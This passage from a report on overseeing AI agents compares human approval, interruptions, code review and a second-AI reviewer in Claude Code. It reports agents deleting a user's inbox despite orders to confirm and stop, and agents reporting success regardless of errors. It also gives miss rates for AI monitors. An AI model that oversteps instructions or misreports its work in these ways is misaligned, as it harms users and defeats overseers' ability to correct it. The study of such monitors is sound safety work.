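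Perhaps writing the rules made participants feel already protected. But Yan assigned some of them to the rules group without randomisation, and the comparison of approval rates excludes actions that a rule had already settled.

In a third group, an AI model approved eight routine actions by itself and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users in this group blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far. Cutting the requests from 18 to 10 saved effort but didn't make people noticeably better at catching them, though even 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

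Some products ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. The user can then judge the whole approach, but relies on the agent to follow the plan and can't foresee what it will find along the way. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's progress at points during the task rather than only at the end.

### Watching the agent and interrupting it

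With experience, users tend to approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a February 2026 study by Anthropic, found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. The share rose to over 40% among experienced users, who had completed roughly 750 sessions according to The Decoder. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%. A turn is the agent's work in response to one message.

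Anthropic's figures suggest that experienced users still pay attention. But they also have more to interrupt when an agent has more freedom, and the interruption rate doesn't show how many errors they missed.

An independent data set also shows that people rarely interrupt agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, but corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7%. Most of their objections therefore came after the agent had finished a turn. A programmer can still reverse a bad edit at that point, but can't stop an email that the agent has already sent.

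Monitoring becomes harder as agents work for longer. In Anthropic's study, the longest turns grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes within three months, and few people will watch a log for that long. The agent can stop and ask a question, and on complex tasks Claude Code did so more than twice as often as users interrupted it. But Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. Both findings can be true if users rarely interrupt either.

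Users also need a way to stop an agent even when it ignores instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a similar weakness in advisory review, where an action can go ahead even if the reviewer rejects it.

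### Reviewing finished code

Many software teams require a colleague to read each proposed change, known as a pull request, before it is added to the shared code. AI now writes a much larger share of that code than it once did. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its filing for a stock-market listing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) also highlights this figure, which does not measure how closely people reviewed the code.

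There is some evidence that people review AI-assisted code less. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Gao and others, who found that pull requests written partly by AI received fewer comments and reviews than those written only by people, and that teams accepted them faster. The code might have been simpler or better, so this doesn't prove that reviewers were careless. Reviewers may also have more to review. Anthropic reports that business customers who let a second AI approve actions submit about 25% more pull requests. If the same reviewers spent the same total time on them, each pull request would get a fifth less time.

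Baumann and colleagues found that in 41% of sessions, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that users committed, or saved to the project. Users kept 65.0% of the lines the agent produced in those sessions, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people and agents both contributed. Code from the agent-written sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves, according to an automated scanner. It is hard to explain by quality alone why users accepted more of the agent's output where the code was less secure. But people may also delegate different kinds of work, and programmers who share their logs may not be typical.

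An agent's report that it has succeeded is nearly worthless as evidence for a reviewer if the agent always reports success. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) found something close to this when agents used code to carry out business tasks. The software gave clear error messages when code failed to run, but often gave no sign when an agent broke a company policy.

Passing the agent's own tests is also weak evidence that the work is correct. *FeatureArc* (2026) gave coding agents projects that grew in stages and judged each stage with hidden tests. Work that passed the agent's own final test passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for work that failed it. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent didn't notice the earlier error and kept building on it. A reviewer who sees that all the tests passed should therefore check whether the agent wrote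 them.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) suggests that agents should supply evidence suited to the task. This might be a screenshot of a web page or a summary of how a data-processing program handled missing values. Such evidence would save reviewers time, but they would still depend on the agent to choose what to include.

### When reviewers see only the result

Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Observability Gap*, showed how accurate feedback on an agent's results can fail to correct its errors. They asked a coding agent to write programs that produced a three-dimensional scene of a house with a few trees and one or two cars. A human evaluator looked only at the finished picture and commented on it. In a successful scene, every object had to be present, resting on the ground, plausibly sized and clear of the others.

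Wang and Wang gave the agent coarse instructions in ten runs, more precise ones in another ten and detailed technical ones in a final ten. No run produced a successful scene. The agent could write the basic functions it needed, but it never worked out how to keep objects apart.

The clearest example came from the group with the most detailed instructions, which told the agent to check each new object for collisions with everything else in the scene. The agent's program included the ground in this check. Because trees and cars have to touch the ground, every position counted as a collision, and the program ran out of time before placing any of them. The evaluator reported that objects were missing. The agent's next version placed the trees and cars but left the house out of the check, and objects overlapped. When the evaluator pointed out the overlap, the agent put everything back into the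 check, including the ground, and the original failure returned.

Both comments were correct, but neither identified the cause, since many faults in a program can make objects overlap or disappear. In a final group of three tests, Wang and Wang told the agent to leave the ground out of the collision check, and it succeeded within three cycles each time.

The study used one evaluator, one task and one family of models. The extra instruction also revealed the solution, so the study doesn't show that the evaluator would have found the fault by reading the code. Wang and Wang suggest a compromise, in which people see reports from inside the program, such as a note that the collision check timed out. That note would have directed the evaluator to the fault without making them read all the code.

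A supervisor in the benefits office could have the same problem. If an agent sets a payment too low because it used another claimant's wages, it may change the formula when told that the payment is too low. The next payment could look right while the wrong wages remain in the file. The supervisor needs to see which records the agent used at each step.

Developers don't always provide such records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research. The developers of 83% of the systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution logs or random seeds needed to reproduce a result.

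### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours. The Financial Times obtained an internal briefing note that linked a "trend of incidents" partly to changes made with AI. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* attributes the requirement to a note from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president.

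Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it does not require such approval, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. The note may have described a proposal, or a rule for only some teams. Without the full document, it isn't clear that the rule took effect, so the case is weak evidence that companies appoint checkers after AI failures.

Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports Amazon's explanation that an engineer in the AI-related incident had acted on inaccurate information. If that is right, a senior engineer reviewing only AI-written code would not have caught the problem. The review rule would also have needed to cover AI advice that leads a person to take a risky action.

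A rule like this could also overload the reviewers. Suppose eight engineers each make five AI-assisted changes a day, and two senior engineers have to approve them. At 15 minutes per change, each senior engineer would spend five hours a day reviewing and would probably start to skim. A team could instead require senior approval only for changes that could bring down the site, much as airlines reserve required inspections for work that could endanger a flight.

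### A second AI as reviewer

In August 2026, Anthropic began making a second AI model the default reviewer in Claude Code for individual subscribers and teams. The model reviews actions before the agent carries them out. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't affect its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user takes over.

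The review has two stages, a fast filter and a slower review of the actions it flags. In Anthropic's tests, the filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the slower review reduced this to 0.4%. But the slower review also let through more harmful actions, in which an agent had really gone beyond its instructions, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. There were only 52 such actions, so the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

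The AI reviewer blocked 89% of the planted commands, while the human testers blocked 13.6%. Its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. If those rates held for the 300-action task described earlier, a human approver would reduce the chance of a harmful action getting through from 26% to about 23%, and the AI reviewer would reduce it to about 3%. The AI reviewer would also block about one harmless action per task.

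Having the testers check commands after the AI would have added little. The AI missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those (about 5%). They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the AI's, so the commands the AI missed were apparently harder for people too.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands, because users chose which arrangement to use, a model graded the harm, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions.

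An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the first model, just as two people can miss the same errors when both read only the AI's summary. Ding and colleagues cite the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, who found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. An AI reviewer from another developer might make different mistakes.

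The danger is smaller when a reviewer uses evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Ding and colleagues point to mathematics, where a program can check every step of a formal proof. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where the contents of each file came from, so it can trace report.csv back to the raw invoices. In their tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it was allowed to block actions, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

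Most office work has no equivalent of a proof checker, so people still have to make some of the decisions. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and concedes that its AI reviewer may make oversight worse for anyone who already checks every action carefully. A benefits office could let a second model screen an agent's routine actions and require a caseworker to check the source records before the agent stops a payment or sends a decision.
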